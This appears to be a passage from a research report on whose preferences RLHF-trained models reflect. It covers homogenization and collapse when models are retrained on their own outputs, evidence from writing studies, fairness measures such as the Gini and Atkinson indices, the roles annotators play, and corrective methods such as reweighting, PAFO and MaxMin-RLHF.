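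### When everyone uses the same model

Even a model with an accurate prior pulls its users' letters towards the average preference, and Theorem 1 gives the combined effect of these shifts. If everyone uses the model, the letters vary less than the users' preferences, and their variance falls further as the interaction cost λ rises. When λ is 1, the formulas give a variance of about 0.53 for the letters, roughly half that of the preferences.

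The result changes if people can write the letter themselves at a fixed loss of Γ. If explaining anything to the model took unlimited effort, everyone would either accept the default or write their own letter. With Γ = 1.4, the 24% of users who are more than 1.18 standard deviations from the average would write their own, and the variance of all the letters would be 0.71. This variance is higher than at λ = 1, even though no user is better off and many are worse off. The variance of outputs is therefore a poor guide to how well a model serves its users.

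In Theorem 2, a model's directional bias shifts the average output in the same direction, but never by more than the bias itself, because some users counteract it. The shift disappears as either explaining or working alone becomes effortless, and approaches the model's full bias when both are prohibitively hard. If everyone uses the model, the shift grows with λ.

If the default letter is one standard deviation more religious than the average user wants, λ is 1 and everyone uses the model, users undo about two thirds of the bias, and the average letter is about 0.33 standard deviations too religious. If users can also write their own letters at a loss of 1, this falls to 0.19. Castro and colleagues expect tools that favour speed, such as Grammarly, or that are hard to steer, such as Midjourney, to pass on more of their bias than a chatbot does.

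### Training on the last model's letters

In the retraining loop, the distribution of letters from each round becomes the next model's prior, and users then decide again how much to explain to it. Castro and colleagues first assume that everyone uses the model and that the original prior matches the population exactly.

With λ at 1, the 61% of users who accept the default in the first round all produce the same letter, so the next prior has a spike at that letter. The other users send messages, and their letters land partway between the default and what they wanted. Users with the most unusual preferences explain the most, and their letters keep the largest share of their distance from the average, which leaves a hump on each side of the spike. In the simulations, these humps act as secondary defaults. The nearest hump pulls a request for a religious letter towards it, which makes that hump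 taller in the next round. Letters can therefore gather around a few standard versions, and their variance can rise for a while.

As the prior narrows, unusual users have to explain more about what they want, as they did with the censored prior. Their explanations only partly compensate, so their letters become more typical, and the next prior, learned from those letters, is even narrower.

To illustrate the scale, suppose the prior stayed normal as it narrowed, although in the loop it does not. With λ at 1, the woman at 2 sends 0.76 nats at the start. By the time the prior's variance has fallen to about 0.0016, a letter worth sending would take about 3.6 nats. Explaining her preference can reduce her loss by at most 4, the squared distance between her preference and the default. By this point, the effort and the remaining error add up to that much, so she gives up and accepts the default.

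Theorem 3 depends on this limit on how much explaining can help. It assumes that preferences are symmetric and bounded, meaning that nobody's preference is beyond some maximum distance from the average, and that no sizeable share of people have exactly the same preference. Under these assumptions, the letters collapse to a single default after a finite number of rounds for any fixed λ above zero.

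If preferences are unbounded but have finite variance, as in a normal distribution, someone is always far enough from the default to find explaining their preferences worthwhile. The letters therefore never collapse completely in a finite number of rounds, though their variance may still shrink towards zero. Castro and colleagues believe the variance does shrink towards zero for a normal population but have not proved it. Simulations cannot settle the question because a computer has to cut off the tails of the distribution, which makes it bounded.

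In the third case, the population's preferences have tails so heavy that their variance is infinite, and the variance of the letters then stays infinite in every round. A few extreme letters can keep it infinite even if most people get the same default, so this result doesn't show that most people's letters stay varied.

The three cases differ only in people so unusual that a survey would hardly ever find one, so data can't easily show which case is right. Any real population has a most unusual member, which suggests the bounded case. But the theorem doesn't establish how many rounds the collapse takes, and a collapse after ten thousand rounds would have no practical importance. Real training is also less extreme than the loop, in which each round's letters replace all earlier data. Castro and colleagues cite research in which models avoided collapse when generated data accumulated alongside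 the original human data.

Castro and colleagues don't prove any results for a loop that starts from an unrepresentative prior, the case most relevant to skewed preference data. They suggest that removing uncommon preferences from the training data could push the loop towards collapse. The outcome of a directional bias is harder to guess. In the example above, a single round of use cut the bias from 1 to 0.33, so users' corrections might gradually remove it. But the next prior would also be narrower, which would make corrections harder.

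### Working alone and adding human data

Theorem 4 shows that if people can work without the model at a finite loss, the variance of outputs stays above a positive floor in every round. If the prior collapsed completely, anyone whose squared distance from the default exceeded Γ would write their own letter. With Γ at 1.4, these are the same 24% of users as before, and their letters alone would bring the variance back to 0.71.

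In the simulations, variety often rises and falls in cycles. As the model's outputs become less varied, the most unusual users stop using it and write their own letters, which enter the next training set. The new model suits these users better, so they return and variety starts to fall again.

Working without the model may be harder for some people than for others. If the difficulty rises steeply with how unusual a person's preferences are, the most unusual users never stop using the model, and the variance settles at the lowest level of the cycle. If the difficulty instead falls fast enough as preferences become more unusual, these people never use the model, and the variance settles at a fairly high level. So when people with unusual tastes lose the skill of writing for themselves, later models also lose a source of variety.

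The rebound also requires that the letters people write themselves reach the training data. Castro and colleagues include all of these letters, but acknowledge that many may go unobserved in practice, which would speed up homogenization. For example, a handwritten condolence letter sent by mail would not enter the next model's training data.

Making interaction easier can restore variety, but only if it happens soon enough. Castro and colleagues prove that some sequences of decreasing interaction effort return the variance to that of the population. For bounded preferences, there are other sequences in which the effort also falls to zero, but the outputs collapse first. Once the prior contains only one letter, messages no longer affect the output, however easy they are to send.

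In another simulation, Castro and colleagues replaced part of each round's training data with data that reflected people's true preferences. When they replaced 1% of the data with data from the most unusual 1% of the population, the variance of outputs settled at 0.57. When they replaced 50% with data from the half of the population closest to the average, it settled at 0.05. About 60% of outputs were the default in the first case and 80% in the second.

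The variance of the injected data explains little of this difference, since the small sample adds about 0.08 to the variance of the training data and the large one about 0.07. Most of the gap must come from how users respond. A prior with some probability far from the centre gives more weight to unusual requests. The people who make those requests therefore keep explaining them, and their letters keep the tails of the distribution filled. Letters near the average mostly repeat what the model already writes.

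The simulation assumes that a developer can identify the most unusual 1%. Quotas for age and country would not identify them, and a filter that keeps only the judgements annotators agree on would tend to remove them.

### When users choose which outputs survive

*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) began a line of research on loops in which people can only choose among the outputs they see, unlike Castro and colleagues' loop, where they can ask for what they want. The model generates K candidates, a user picks one with probability proportional to exp(r), where r is the candidate's reward, and only the picks train the next model. The paper's example is JourneyDB, a dataset of Midjourney images that users had chosen to enlarge.

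When K is very large, each round multiplies every output's probability by a factor proportional to exp(r). After t rounds, the effect is the same as RLHF with a penalty strength β of 1/t. If 55% of people prefer one of two letters, five rounds raise that letter's share of outputs from 50% to 73%, as RLHF did with β at 0.2. With fewer candidates per request, the share rises more slowly, taking ten rounds to reach 73% when there are two. Although nobody trained a reward model, only the outputs with the highest reward remain in the long run.

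Adding real data in each round limits the drift. Ferbach and colleagues prove that the outputs stay within a fixed distance of the real data if users' picks make up less than 1/K of the training set, where K is the number of candidates users see. They also retrained an image generator on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes, and kept images that a classifier recognised with confidence. Some classes grew at the expense of others, although they did not select images by class. When two thirds of the training data were real images, the classes stayed roughly even.

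This theory gives all users the same reward, so it treats the 45% who choose the other letter as people with the same tastes who chose differently by chance. Zhao, Fu and Pham (2025), in *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation*, allow tastes to differ and find that outputs still converge on those with the highest average utility. But they model the differences as random noise that is independent for each candidate, so nobody in their theory consistently prefers religious letters.

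Consistent differences in users' preferences can change the result. Suppose the model starts with an even mix of secular and religious letters. When offered both kinds, 55% of users always pick a secular letter and the other 45% always pick a religious one. With two candidates per request, secular letters eventually make up all of the outputs. With three candidates they settle at 65%, and with four at 59%.

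A smaller minority may lose its letters even with four candidates. If religious letters make up a tiny share q of the outputs, about Kq of the menus of K candidates include one. If a share m of users want such letters, they make up about mKq of the next model's outputs. Religious letters therefore recover only if mK is greater than 1. With four candidates, they die out if fewer than a quarter of users want them, even though those users choose one every time they see it.

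The people who select outputs may also differ from the people who use the model. Wei and Zhang (2025), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data*, prove that a model repeatedly trained on its own selected outputs can still converge on users' preferences when some selectors have different tastes, if those selectors' rewards correlate positively with users' rewards, but that convergence is not guaranteed if the correlation is negative.

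### When preferences change too

All of these theories hold people's preferences fixed. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026) instead let users' shared preference move a little towards the model's average output after every round. If the model trains only on users' picks, it can end up producing a single output, which users also prefer. Any output can become that one, and it will if it starts far enough ahead in both the model and users' preferences.

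Under these assumptions, a skewed starting model can do lasting harm. If unrepresentative annotators made the model favor secular letters strongly enough, people could come to prefer those letters because they kept seeing them. In a later survey, people would report being satisfied, and their preferences would match the model's outputs.

With enough real data in each round of training, every starting point leads to the same final mix. The mathematical guarantee requires more than five sixths of the data to be real even when users choose almost at random. When choices are as sharp as those in the experiments, it requires generated data to make up less than one part in ten billion. Much less real data may be enough in practice. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, 90% real images kept the classes close to even whether users initially preferred airplanes or cats.

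Without real data, airplanes grew from about 10% of the images to over 95% in 20 rounds when users initially preferred them, and cats came to dominate when users initially preferred cats. These runs provide little evidence about the effect of changing preferences, because preferences moved only 1% of the way towards the model's outputs in each round. Ferbach and colleagues had already observed a similar collapse to airplanes with a fixed preference.

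The table compares the long-run results when nobody adds fresh human data.

| What users can do | Their preferences | Long-run result |
|---|---|---|
| Explain what they want or accept the default | Varied and fixed | Collapse to the default in finite time if preferences are bounded |
| The same, or work alone | Varied and fixed | Variance stays above a floor and may cycle |
| Pick among candidates | Shared and fixed | Only the outputs with the highest reward remain |
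| Pick among candidates | Shared, drifting towards the outputs | An output with a large enough early lead takes over |

When a model has almost stopped producing a certain kind of letter, people who can explain what they want, or write it themselves, can bring that kind back, but those who can only pick among candidates have to wait until one happens to appear.

### Evidence from people who write with AI

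Experiments generally find that people produce more similar work when they use AI. *Generative AI and Creativity* (2025), a meta-analysis, estimates that creative work made with AI is 0.86 standard deviations less diverse than work by people alone. The estimate is based on only six measurements from 1,017 participants, and its 95% interval is 0.40 to 1.33.

The petition site Change.org provided a much larger test when it added a tool that drafts a petition from a short description. The United States, Britain and Canada got the tool eleven weeks before Australia. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues, 2025) compared how petitions changed in those three countries with how they changed in Australia. Access to the tool raised the average similarity between two petitions by 0.056, or 23%. Raters judged the petitions better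 written, but they did not attract more comments or signatures.

This is strong evidence that the tool made petitions more alike, but Corpus and colleagues did not identify the mechanism. Writers may have accepted drafts that fitted them poorly because explaining what they wanted in more detail took effort, as in Castro and colleagues' theory. But every draft came from the same model with the same hidden prompt, so petitions might have become more alike even if writers had given detailed explanations.

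*AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (2024) reports a smaller experiment that comes closer to testing a skewed default. In it, 118 people in India and the United States wrote short texts, about half of them with a model that suggested the next few words. When people wrote about their favourite food, the model's first suggestion was always pizza or sushi, and for their favourite festival it was always Christmas. The similarity between Indian and American texts rose from 0.48 without suggestions to 0.54 with them. Indians' texts also moved closer to Americans' unaided writing than Americans' texts did to Indians' unaided writing.

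That fits Theorem 2, in which a biased default shifts the average output even though users can correct it. The evidence that Indian writers had to work harder is weaker. They changed a suggestion in 63.5% of tasks, and Americans did so in 59.4%. The study reports this difference as significant, but its test treats 100 resamplings of the same data as if they were new observations. The 4-point gap is smaller than the uncertainty in either figure and could easily be chance.

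In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) asked 100 Americans to write about whether money leads to happiness and let 55 of them use a chatbot however they liked. Essays by people who relied heavily on it clustered together and were 69% more likely to take a neutral position than essays by people without access. These heavy users said their essays sounded less like them, but they were just as satisfied. Light users' essays were much like those of people without access.

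Heavy users were satisfied, as the theory predicts for people who knowingly accept a poorer fit. But they are supposed to accept it in exchange for saved effort, and they did not report struggling any less with the essay. Users also chose how much to use the chatbot, so heavy users may have differed from light users from the start.

A second experiment by Abdulhai and colleagues fits the theory less well. They gave three models 86 essays that students had written before ChatGPT existed, along with an expert's feedback, and compared the models' revisions with the students' own. On a two-dimensional map of meaning, the models moved the essays in a common direction, into a region with no human-written essays. The shift was large even when the researchers asked only for minimal edits or grammar corrections.

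A finished essay shows very precisely what its author wants, so the ideal model in Castro and colleagues' theory would barely have changed it. The theory also predicts that texts will move towards the human average, not outside the human range. Some homogenization therefore seems to come from models' own writing tendencies, even when users have put in plenty of effort.

Training on human judgements may be one source of these habits. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) describes an experiment by Padmakumar and He in which people wrote essays with a base model, with InstructGPT or alone. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) reports that the essays written with InstructGPT were less diverse. But InstructGPT was also trained on example answers written by contractors, so the preference data may not be the cause.

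*Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025) reports that varying the AI's persona can reduce homogenization. One would expect this if a shared default caused the similarity, whether because people accept that default to save effort or because the model keeps returning to it.

Researchers could tell these explanations apart by recording what people want before they see any AI text, then randomly making those preferences easier or harder to explain. If the effort of explaining is the cause, outputs should be more varied when explaining is easier, and the people who drift furthest from their own preferences should be those whose preferences are moderately rather than extremely unusual. *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026) notes that in most studies a person is in charge of the writing and AI only assists, so little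 is known about how the person's share of the work affects diversity.

None of these experiments retrained a model on what people wrote with it. The closest evidence is in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025), which found that the diversity of concepts in WildChat conversations fell when new versions of the models came out. The paper calls this partial support for a feedback loop. But a new version may attract different users or lead people to use it for different tasks, so diversity could have fallen even if no model had learned from earlier outputs.

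## What fairness to users with different preferences could mean

A developer who knew exactly how a model's preference prior differed from people's preferences would still have to decide whether the difference was unfair, and to whom. Critics may call a skewed model unfair for three reasons, any of which can be true without the others: some users get worse results, some groups are portrayed negatively or left out, and some people had no say in how the model behaves.

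The man who wants condolence letters in comic verse could complain only about how well the model serves him. Suppose the developer drew a fair sample of the population that happened to include him. He voted for verse, but nearly everyone else voted for solemn prose, so he now has to give the model long instructions whenever he wants such a letter. He had the same say as everyone else, and nobody portrayed him badly.

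If an image generator draws nearly all surgeons as men, a female surgeon who never uses it could complain only about how it portrays surgeons. The users who asked for the pictures may like them, and half of the annotators may have been women.

The Sikh woman in the English town gets the brief, secular letter she wants, and the letter does not depict her. But if the developer consulted only its own staff, she had no say, and the model suits her because the staff happen to share her taste.

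How a model serves and portrays users is a matter of outcome fairness, while whether users have a say in decisions is a matter of procedural fairness. Gabriel (2020) argues in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* that theorists should look for fair principles for AI rather than true moral ones, because people disagree about morality. According to a University of Oxford talk abstract, developers also owe a justification to the people their systems affect, and the principles a system follows should come from fair processes.

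A fair procedure can still treat a minority badly, since 80% of people can outvote the other 20% every time. Someone with unusual tastes in length, formality and religion may lose all three votes and get a letter that is wrong in all three respects. The usual defence of majority rule, that today's losers may win the next vote, is weak for such a person.

### What the annotators are for

Whether an unrepresentative pool of annotators is a fault depends on why the developer consulted them. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles. Annotators may extend the designers' own judgement to cases the designers have no time to judge. They may supply evidence about facts or about what a community believes or prefers. Or they may have authority, so that the developer has a reason to act on their decision whether or not it is correct, as people do with a legislature's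 decision.

| Role | Whom to recruit | What an unrepresentative pool means |
|---|---|---|
| Extension | People who judge as the designers would | Not a fault |
| Evidence about facts | People with relevant knowledge or experience | A fault if it omits people who would notice what others miss |
| Evidence about a community's preferences | A proportional sample, or good judges of the community's views | A wrong estimate, and a wrong to the people left out |
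| Authority | A random, representative group | The group has no right to decide |

OpenAI and Anthropic both relied on small, unrepresentative pools of workers in 2022, but Coyne assigns the pools different roles. OpenAI's researchers wrote that they were aligning InstructGPT to their own preferences, and they screened contractors for agreement with those preferences. Coyne treats the contractors' judgments as an extension of the researchers' own, so the contractors' backgrounds matter only if they made the contractors worse at applying OpenAI's standards. Anthropic let its workers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit and did not filter them for agreement. Coyne treats these workers' judgments as evidence, and a pool drawn entirely from the United States leaves some of that evidence out.

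Extension addresses only the complaint about the pool. If OpenAI's preferences suit a user badly, that user still gets a bad letter and can still object that those preferences should not be the standard.

How a developer should handle disagreement also depends on the annotators' role. If annotators are reporting a fact, a dissenter is probably mistaken, and the developer can reasonably keep only the majority's answer. If they are reporting a community's preferences, the developer wants to measure the disagreement itself. Coyne calls a process self-defeating when its parts serve incompatible roles. By that standard, NVIDIA's procedure for HelpSteer3 is self-defeating on matters of taste, because it recruits a wide range of annotators and then discards dissenting annotations.

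Coyne's worst case is a company that advertises its annotators as independent but keeps control of the result. The annotators then appear responsible for harm, although the company made the decisions.

Coyne assigns annotators a role based on what kind of standard applies to the question. Annotators should provide evidence about whether a medication dose is correct, and evidence of community standards when the question is whether a word is offensive. They should have authority over whether a model takes sides in a political controversy. Designers can decide the model's tone, partly because the product is theirs.

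A condolence letter falls between these categories. Its length is a matter of style, but whether it mentions God by default involves questions that divide whole societies. The argument from ownership is also weaker when users have few alternatives to the product.

Authority is the hardest role to justify. Coyne accepts that a lone annotator has no authority, and bases the case for annotators' authority on random selection, representativeness and the developer's consent to be bound. None of the pools in this report's earlier examples meets all three conditions. The philosophers Nick Schuster and Daniel Kilov are more pessimistic about current practice. According to MINT's *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment* (2025), they argue that on morally controversial matters RLHF neither provides good evidence for a model's answers nor gives them political legitimacy.

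### Measuring who gets good service

Complaints about service are the easiest to measure. Gowaikar, Berard and colleagues (2025), in *From Efficiency to Equity*, adapt measures that economists use for income. The simplest are the average accuracy with which a model predicts users' choices and its accuracy for the worst-served user. The Gini index measures how unequal users' accuracies are. If a_u is the accuracy for user u, m the average and n the number of users, then

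Gini = (sum of |a_u − a_v| over all pairs of users u and v) / (2n²m)

where each pair counts in both orders. The Atkinson index adds a parameter, ε, for how much inequality matters:

Atkinson = 1 − (1/m) × [average of a_u^(1−ε)]^(1/(1−ε))

At ε = 1, the geometric mean of the accuracies replaces the part after the multiplication sign. Both indices are zero when every user gets the same accuracy.

Suppose 80% of users belong to a majority and 20% to a minority, and a developer must choose between two models.

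| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy for the majority | 90% | 80% |
| Accuracy for the minority | 50% | 75% |
| Average | 82% | 79% |
| Worst-off group | 50% | 75% |
| Gini | 0.078 | 0.010 |
| Atkinson, ε = 2 | 0.054 | 0.001 |

X has the better average, but Y is more equal and better for the worst-off group. Neither model is a Pareto improvement on the other, meaning a change that makes somebody better off and nobody worse off. A third model with accuracies of 90% and 60% would be a Pareto improvement on X.

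For every 100 users, moving from X to Y takes 10 points from each of 80 people and gives 25 points to each of 20. That is 800 points lost and 500 gained, so Y is better only if a point for a minority user counts more than 1.6 times as much as a point for a majority user. The Atkinson index is one way to set that weight, through a parameter ε that the developer has to choose. Multiplying the average accuracy by one minus the index gives the accuracy that, if every user had it, would be as good as the actual distribution. This value is higher for X when ε is 1 (80.0 versus 79.0) and higher for Y when ε is 2 (78.9 versus 77.6).

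Giving priority to the worst-off has a philosophical basis in the work of John Rawls, which Gowaikar and colleagues cite. Gabriel argues in a later essay that where egalitarian norms of justice apply to an AI system, the system's effects on the worst-off require particular attention. That argument is stronger for a system that helps decide who gets medical care than for one that drafts condolence letters.

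A less demanding standard sets a floor below which no person or group may fall. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) shows how to maximize average welfare while limiting the harm to any person or group, assuming that each person's utility is a weighted sum of known features. In the example, a floor of 60% rules out X, but a floor of 45% allows it, and X then wins because it has the highest average. Raising the floor as far as possible gives the worst-off standard.

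Equality indices can mislead when a developer uses them alone. A model with 50% accuracy for everyone has a Gini index of zero, but the minority does no better than under X and the majority does much worse.

The indices also depend on whether they are calculated from successes or failures. Gowaikar and colleagues compared PickScore with CLIP on Pick-a-Pic users who appeared in the training data and had more than 20 test comparisons. Average accuracy rose from 51% with CLIP to 65% with PickScore, and the Gini index fell by about a quarter. But the gap between the best- and worst-served users stayed at 92 percentage points, and the index rises by about 30% when calculated from the error rates implied by the same results. This is because the index divides the gaps between users by the average, and the average error fell by a larger proportion than the gaps did.

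Some of the differences between users are also due to chance. If a model's true accuracy for a user is 65%, its measured accuracy on 20 comparisons will typically be off by about 11 points. The standard deviation across users was 18 points, so chance could explain up to a third of the variance. These results all concern how well a scorer predicts choices, and Halpern and colleagues point out that a reward model with good properties need not produce a generative model that has them.

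### A share of the outputs

Proportional influence is a different standard, under which a group's share of the outputs should match its share of the population. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) defines it through first choices. If a share w of people like a response best, the model should produce it with probability at least αw, where α is between 0 and 1, and 1 means perfect proportionality. RLHF without a penalty for drifting from the starting model fails this test for every α above zero, because a response that 50.1% of people prefer can make up all of the outputs.

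Suppose 80% of users want a secular letter, 20% want a religious one, and the model cannot tell them apart.

| How often the model writes each letter | Majority users who get their choice | Minority users who get theirs | All users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always secular | 100% | 0% | 80% |
| 80% secular, 20% religious | 80% | 20% | 68% |
| Half and half | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Always writing the secular letter gives the best average result, and an even split is best for the worst-off group. Proportional influence falls between them on both measures. It makes more sense for the pictures of surgeons, where the mix across thousands of images matters, than for a woman who needs one letter and has a one in five chance of getting the kind she needs.

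Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their standard ignores everything below a person's first choice, so a compromise gets no credit for being acceptable to everyone. The standard also counts people without weighing what is at stake for them. *The Fair Treatment of Unequal Claims*, a talk abstract that draws on the philosopher John Broome, holds that fairness requires respecting claims in proportion to their strength. On that view, a bereaved family's claim to a suitable text could outweigh the claims of many people with only a mild preference about its tone.

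### Users, everyone affected, or one country

All of these measures depend on the choice of target population. In the example of X and Y, Y has the higher average if the minority makes up more than two sevenths (about 29%) of that population. If the minority makes up 20% of a chatbot's users but 35% of a country's people, switching the target population from the users to the country could therefore change the choice from X to Y.

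Counting only current users is simple, but it rewards a developer for driving people away. If half of the minority stops using model X, average accuracy for the remaining users rises from 82% to nearly 86%.

*Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* instead starts from everyone a system will affect. For a condolence letter, that includes the colleague whose mother has died. The colleague may be an atheist and receive a page of scripture. The objection is that a widely used model may affect almost anyone, and most of them only slightly. One reply is to have a selected group, such as a citizens' assembly, represent everyone.

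A single country has institutions that could give such an assembly authority, but a representative sample of Americans has no obvious right to decide what Indians read. Coyne recommends separate annotation processes for separate qualities, and the target population could also differ by quality. Users could decide the length of their own letters, the people at risk could help define harm, and each country could settle its own political questions, though someone would still have to decide which group answers which question.

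### Preferences that are prejudiced or dangerous

Representing every preference would mean representing those of people who want to demean a minority or build a weapon. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) notes that preferences may be misinformed, harmful or adaptive, meaning that people have come to want what they are used to getting. It concludes that there must be limits on what users can get a system to do to others.

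Anyone who can exclude bad preferences can also exclude unpopular ones. Wojtowicz and colleagues propose limiting the harm an output may do, which partly avoids this problem. A developer can then count everyone's preferences, without judging their motives, and still reject outputs that harm a person or group too much. Comic verse would pass such a test even if every annotator disliked it. But deciding what counts as harm, and how much is too much, requires a moral judgement that can't be found in any preference dataset.

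Recording a preference is also different from acting on it. If a representative sample favoured images in which doctors are White, a developer would have accurate evidence of a prejudice but would not be obliged by that evidence to reproduce the prejudice. Annotators could oblige the developer to do so only if they had authority, and Coyne says that their discretion should not necessarily be unlimited.

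### Whether demographic quotas capture preferences

Quotas by age, sex and ethnicity assume that these traits are good predictors of what people want. Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* by training a model to predict individual people's ratings and measuring how much information about each person improved its predictions. Demographic details generally helped little, except on a set of political opinion questions, where party affiliation was highly informative. A short written description of the person's values, which another model inferred from their earlier ratings, helped more than demographics in four of the five datasets that allowed the comparison.

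The researchers also sorted people into groups by their values. For ratings of toxic language, knowing which of just two groups a person belonged to gave 60% as much useful information as that person's own earlier ratings. People were harder to sort for hate speech and moral judgements.

Two other studies had similar findings. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, read 1,500 PRISM participants' descriptions of how an AI system should behave. Men were 12.5 percentage points less likely than others to ask for helpfulness or friendliness, one of the larger differences in the study. These comparisons were exploratory, and two people coding the same answers agreed only moderately. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026), annotators from different demographic groups were about equally likely to favour actions that expressed a given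 trait, but most of the annotators lived in the United States or Britain. Groups with similar averages can also disagree about particular cases.

A developer who wants to represent preferences would therefore do better to sample people by what they choose. Even this would miss the man with the comic verse if none of the options included any. Quotas are still useful when annotators are supposed to have authority, because people can check whether their group was included. Quotas can also bring in people who notice harms that others overlook. But setting them requires population figures, which Zhang and colleagues could not always get for ethnicity.

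### Whether personalization removes the problem

If a model could learn what each user wants, the developer would not have to choose between users' preferences. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (Gârbacea, 2026) calls personalization a Pareto improvement, because people with unusual tastes gain and nobody else loses. This is a strong argument for personalizing length and tone, but it holds only if the model learns the unusual tastes. In the PAFO experiments, personalized reward models still predicted minority choices less well than majority ones.

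A new user has no history, so someone has to choose a default. Learning her preferences also means collecting data that a system could use to infer her politics or health. Some people do not want customization. Of the PRISM participants, 12% asked for some form of it and 1% asked for the opposite.

Personalizing an image generator does not help a woman surgeon who never uses it. If the generator learns that each of its users expects surgeons to be men, its pictures of surgeons may no longer include women.

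Gârbacea accepts that some behaviour must stay the same for everyone, including factual accuracy and the refusal to produce content that harms third parties. According to *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, similarly wants society to set broad limits and users to choose within them. Gârbacea proposes setting the limits through open deliberation, with a right to contest the result, which again raises the question of who has authority.

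People disagree about what limits a model should have. Among the PRISM participants who mentioned guardrails, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale found that 65% wanted them, 23% rejected them and the rest had mixed feelings. Of all participants, 49% asked for truth, but some meant expert consensus and others meant unpopular views. One participant wanted to rehearse coming out to a transphobic parent, and the model refused to play the parent. A rule that allowed the rehearsal might also help somebody write abuse, and developers could not decide what to allow just from knowing each user's preferences.

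## What corrects the skew, and at what cost

Once a developer has decided whose preferences should count, it can correct a skewed model by reweighting the data, changing how it trains the model, asking the public what the model should do, or letting users set their own preferences. Each correction requires knowledge the developer may lack, such as which annotators belong to the group the model serves badly.

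### Weighting the people already sampled

The cheapest correction keeps the existing data and counts some annotators more than others. In post-stratification, a method from survey research, every annotator in a group gets the weight

w = (group's share of the target population) / (group's share of the sample)

Suppose 950 of 1,000 annotators come from a majority group and 50 from a minority that makes up 20% of the population. The weights are 0.80/0.95, or 0.84, for the majority and 0.20/0.05, or 4, for the minority. If 30% of the majority and 80% of the minority want a prayer in a condolence letter, estimated demand is 32.5% before weighting and 40%, the correct figure, after it. To train a reward model this way, the developer multiplies each comparison's contribution to the training error by the annotator's weight.

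Unequal weights make the result noisier. Survey statisticians estimate how many equally weighted people would give the same precision with

effective sample size = (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights)

Here the effective sample size is 1,000²/1,474, or about 680, so the correction reduces it by roughly a third. The developer also still has data from only 50 people in the minority, so the margin of error on the minority's 80% is 11 percentage points, compared with 3 points for the majority's 30%. Hiring another 188 people from the minority would balance the sample without weights and cut the minority's margin to 5 points.

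Weighting becomes much less reliable as the minority's share of the sample shrinks. If only five of the 1,000 annotators were from the minority, each would get a weight of 40, so one careless minority annotator would count as much as 50 majority annotators. The effective sample size would fall to about 116.

Reweighting also requires the developer to know each annotator's group and each group's share of the population, and group membership has to predict preferences. If the few Sikh annotators in a sample happen to like brief secular letters, giving them more weight makes the model more secular. Weights cannot recover a preference that nobody recorded, so the developer first has to show annotators varied candidate answers. Even ideal weights correct only the sampling skew, so optimization would still enlarge the majority's share of the outputs.

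### Combining specialists in one reward model

In experiments by Zhao and colleagues, reward models made less accurate predictions for simulated users with rare tastes, even when the models had some information about each user. The researchers compared weighting with their own method, PAFO, as ways to help these users.

PAFO first sorts the training users by their preferences into a majority and one or more minorities. The researchers then train a personalised reward model on everyone's comparisons. This model serves as the majority's specialist because the majority supplies most of the comparisons. For each minority, they train a copy of the model further on that minority's comparisons to produce its own specialist.

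These specialists become teachers for a single final model, which starts as a copy of a minority specialist. For each comparison, the specialist for that user's group gives a probability that the user prefers the first response. The final model learns to match this probability from the user's identity and past choices, without seeing the group label. Its training error is

α × (error on the recorded choice) + (1 − α) × (mismatch with the specialist)

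where α sets the balance between the two. If a user with literary tastes is comparing rhymed job-hunting advice with a sober version, the specialist for literary tastes might put the chance that she prefers the rhyme at 80%. The final model would then learn to predict 80% for her while still predicting a low figure for most other people.

The table compares the results with P-RLHF, the personalised reward model on which PAFO builds.

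| Reward model | PersonalLLM, minority | PersonalLLM, majority | DSP, minority | DSP, majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P-RLHF | 70.3% | 89.3% | 69.7% | 78.4% |
| Weighting | 73.3% | 90.1% | 72.7% | 76.4% |
| PAFO | 75.0% | 91.1% | 74.5% | 78.7% |

Weighting helped both the minority and the majority on PersonalLLM, but on DSP it raised minority accuracy by 3 points and lowered majority accuracy by 2. PAFO helped minorities on both datasets without hurting the majority. The specialist models seem to matter, because minority accuracy hardly changed when the researchers used the majority's model as the teacher for every comparison.

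PAFO's improvement is smaller than the paper's headline figures of 18 and 43 points, because those figures compare it with a reward model that has no information about users. P-RLHF alone accounts for 14 and 38 of those points. The PersonalLLM percentages are also consistent with a test set of only 300 minority comparisons. If that was its size, PAFO got five more right than weighting did, which could be chance. The DSP results are firmer because PAFO beat weighting for both groups.

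PAFO needs group labels only during training, so it suits a chatbot that has no record of which users are in a preference minority. But it relies partly on numbers learned for each user, which don't exist for new users. It also leaves minority and majority accuracy 16 points apart on PersonalLLM and 4 points apart on DSP.

### Training for the group that fares worst

A better reward model does not by itself change whom the generative model serves, because training may still maximise the average reward. *MaxMin-RLHF* (2024) changes the goal. It learns a reward model for each group and then looks for the generative model that maximises

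the lowest, across groups, of [average reward for the group − β × drift from the starting model]

Suppose secular users value a secular letter at 1 and a letter with one line of prayer at 0.7, while religious users value them at 0 and 0.8. If 80% of users are secular, always writing the secular letter gives the highest average, 0.80, but gives religious users 0. If we ignore the drift penalty, a model following the max-min rule writes the prayer letter about nine times in ten. Both groups then get about 0.73, so the average falls by 0.07 and the worst-off group gains 0.73.

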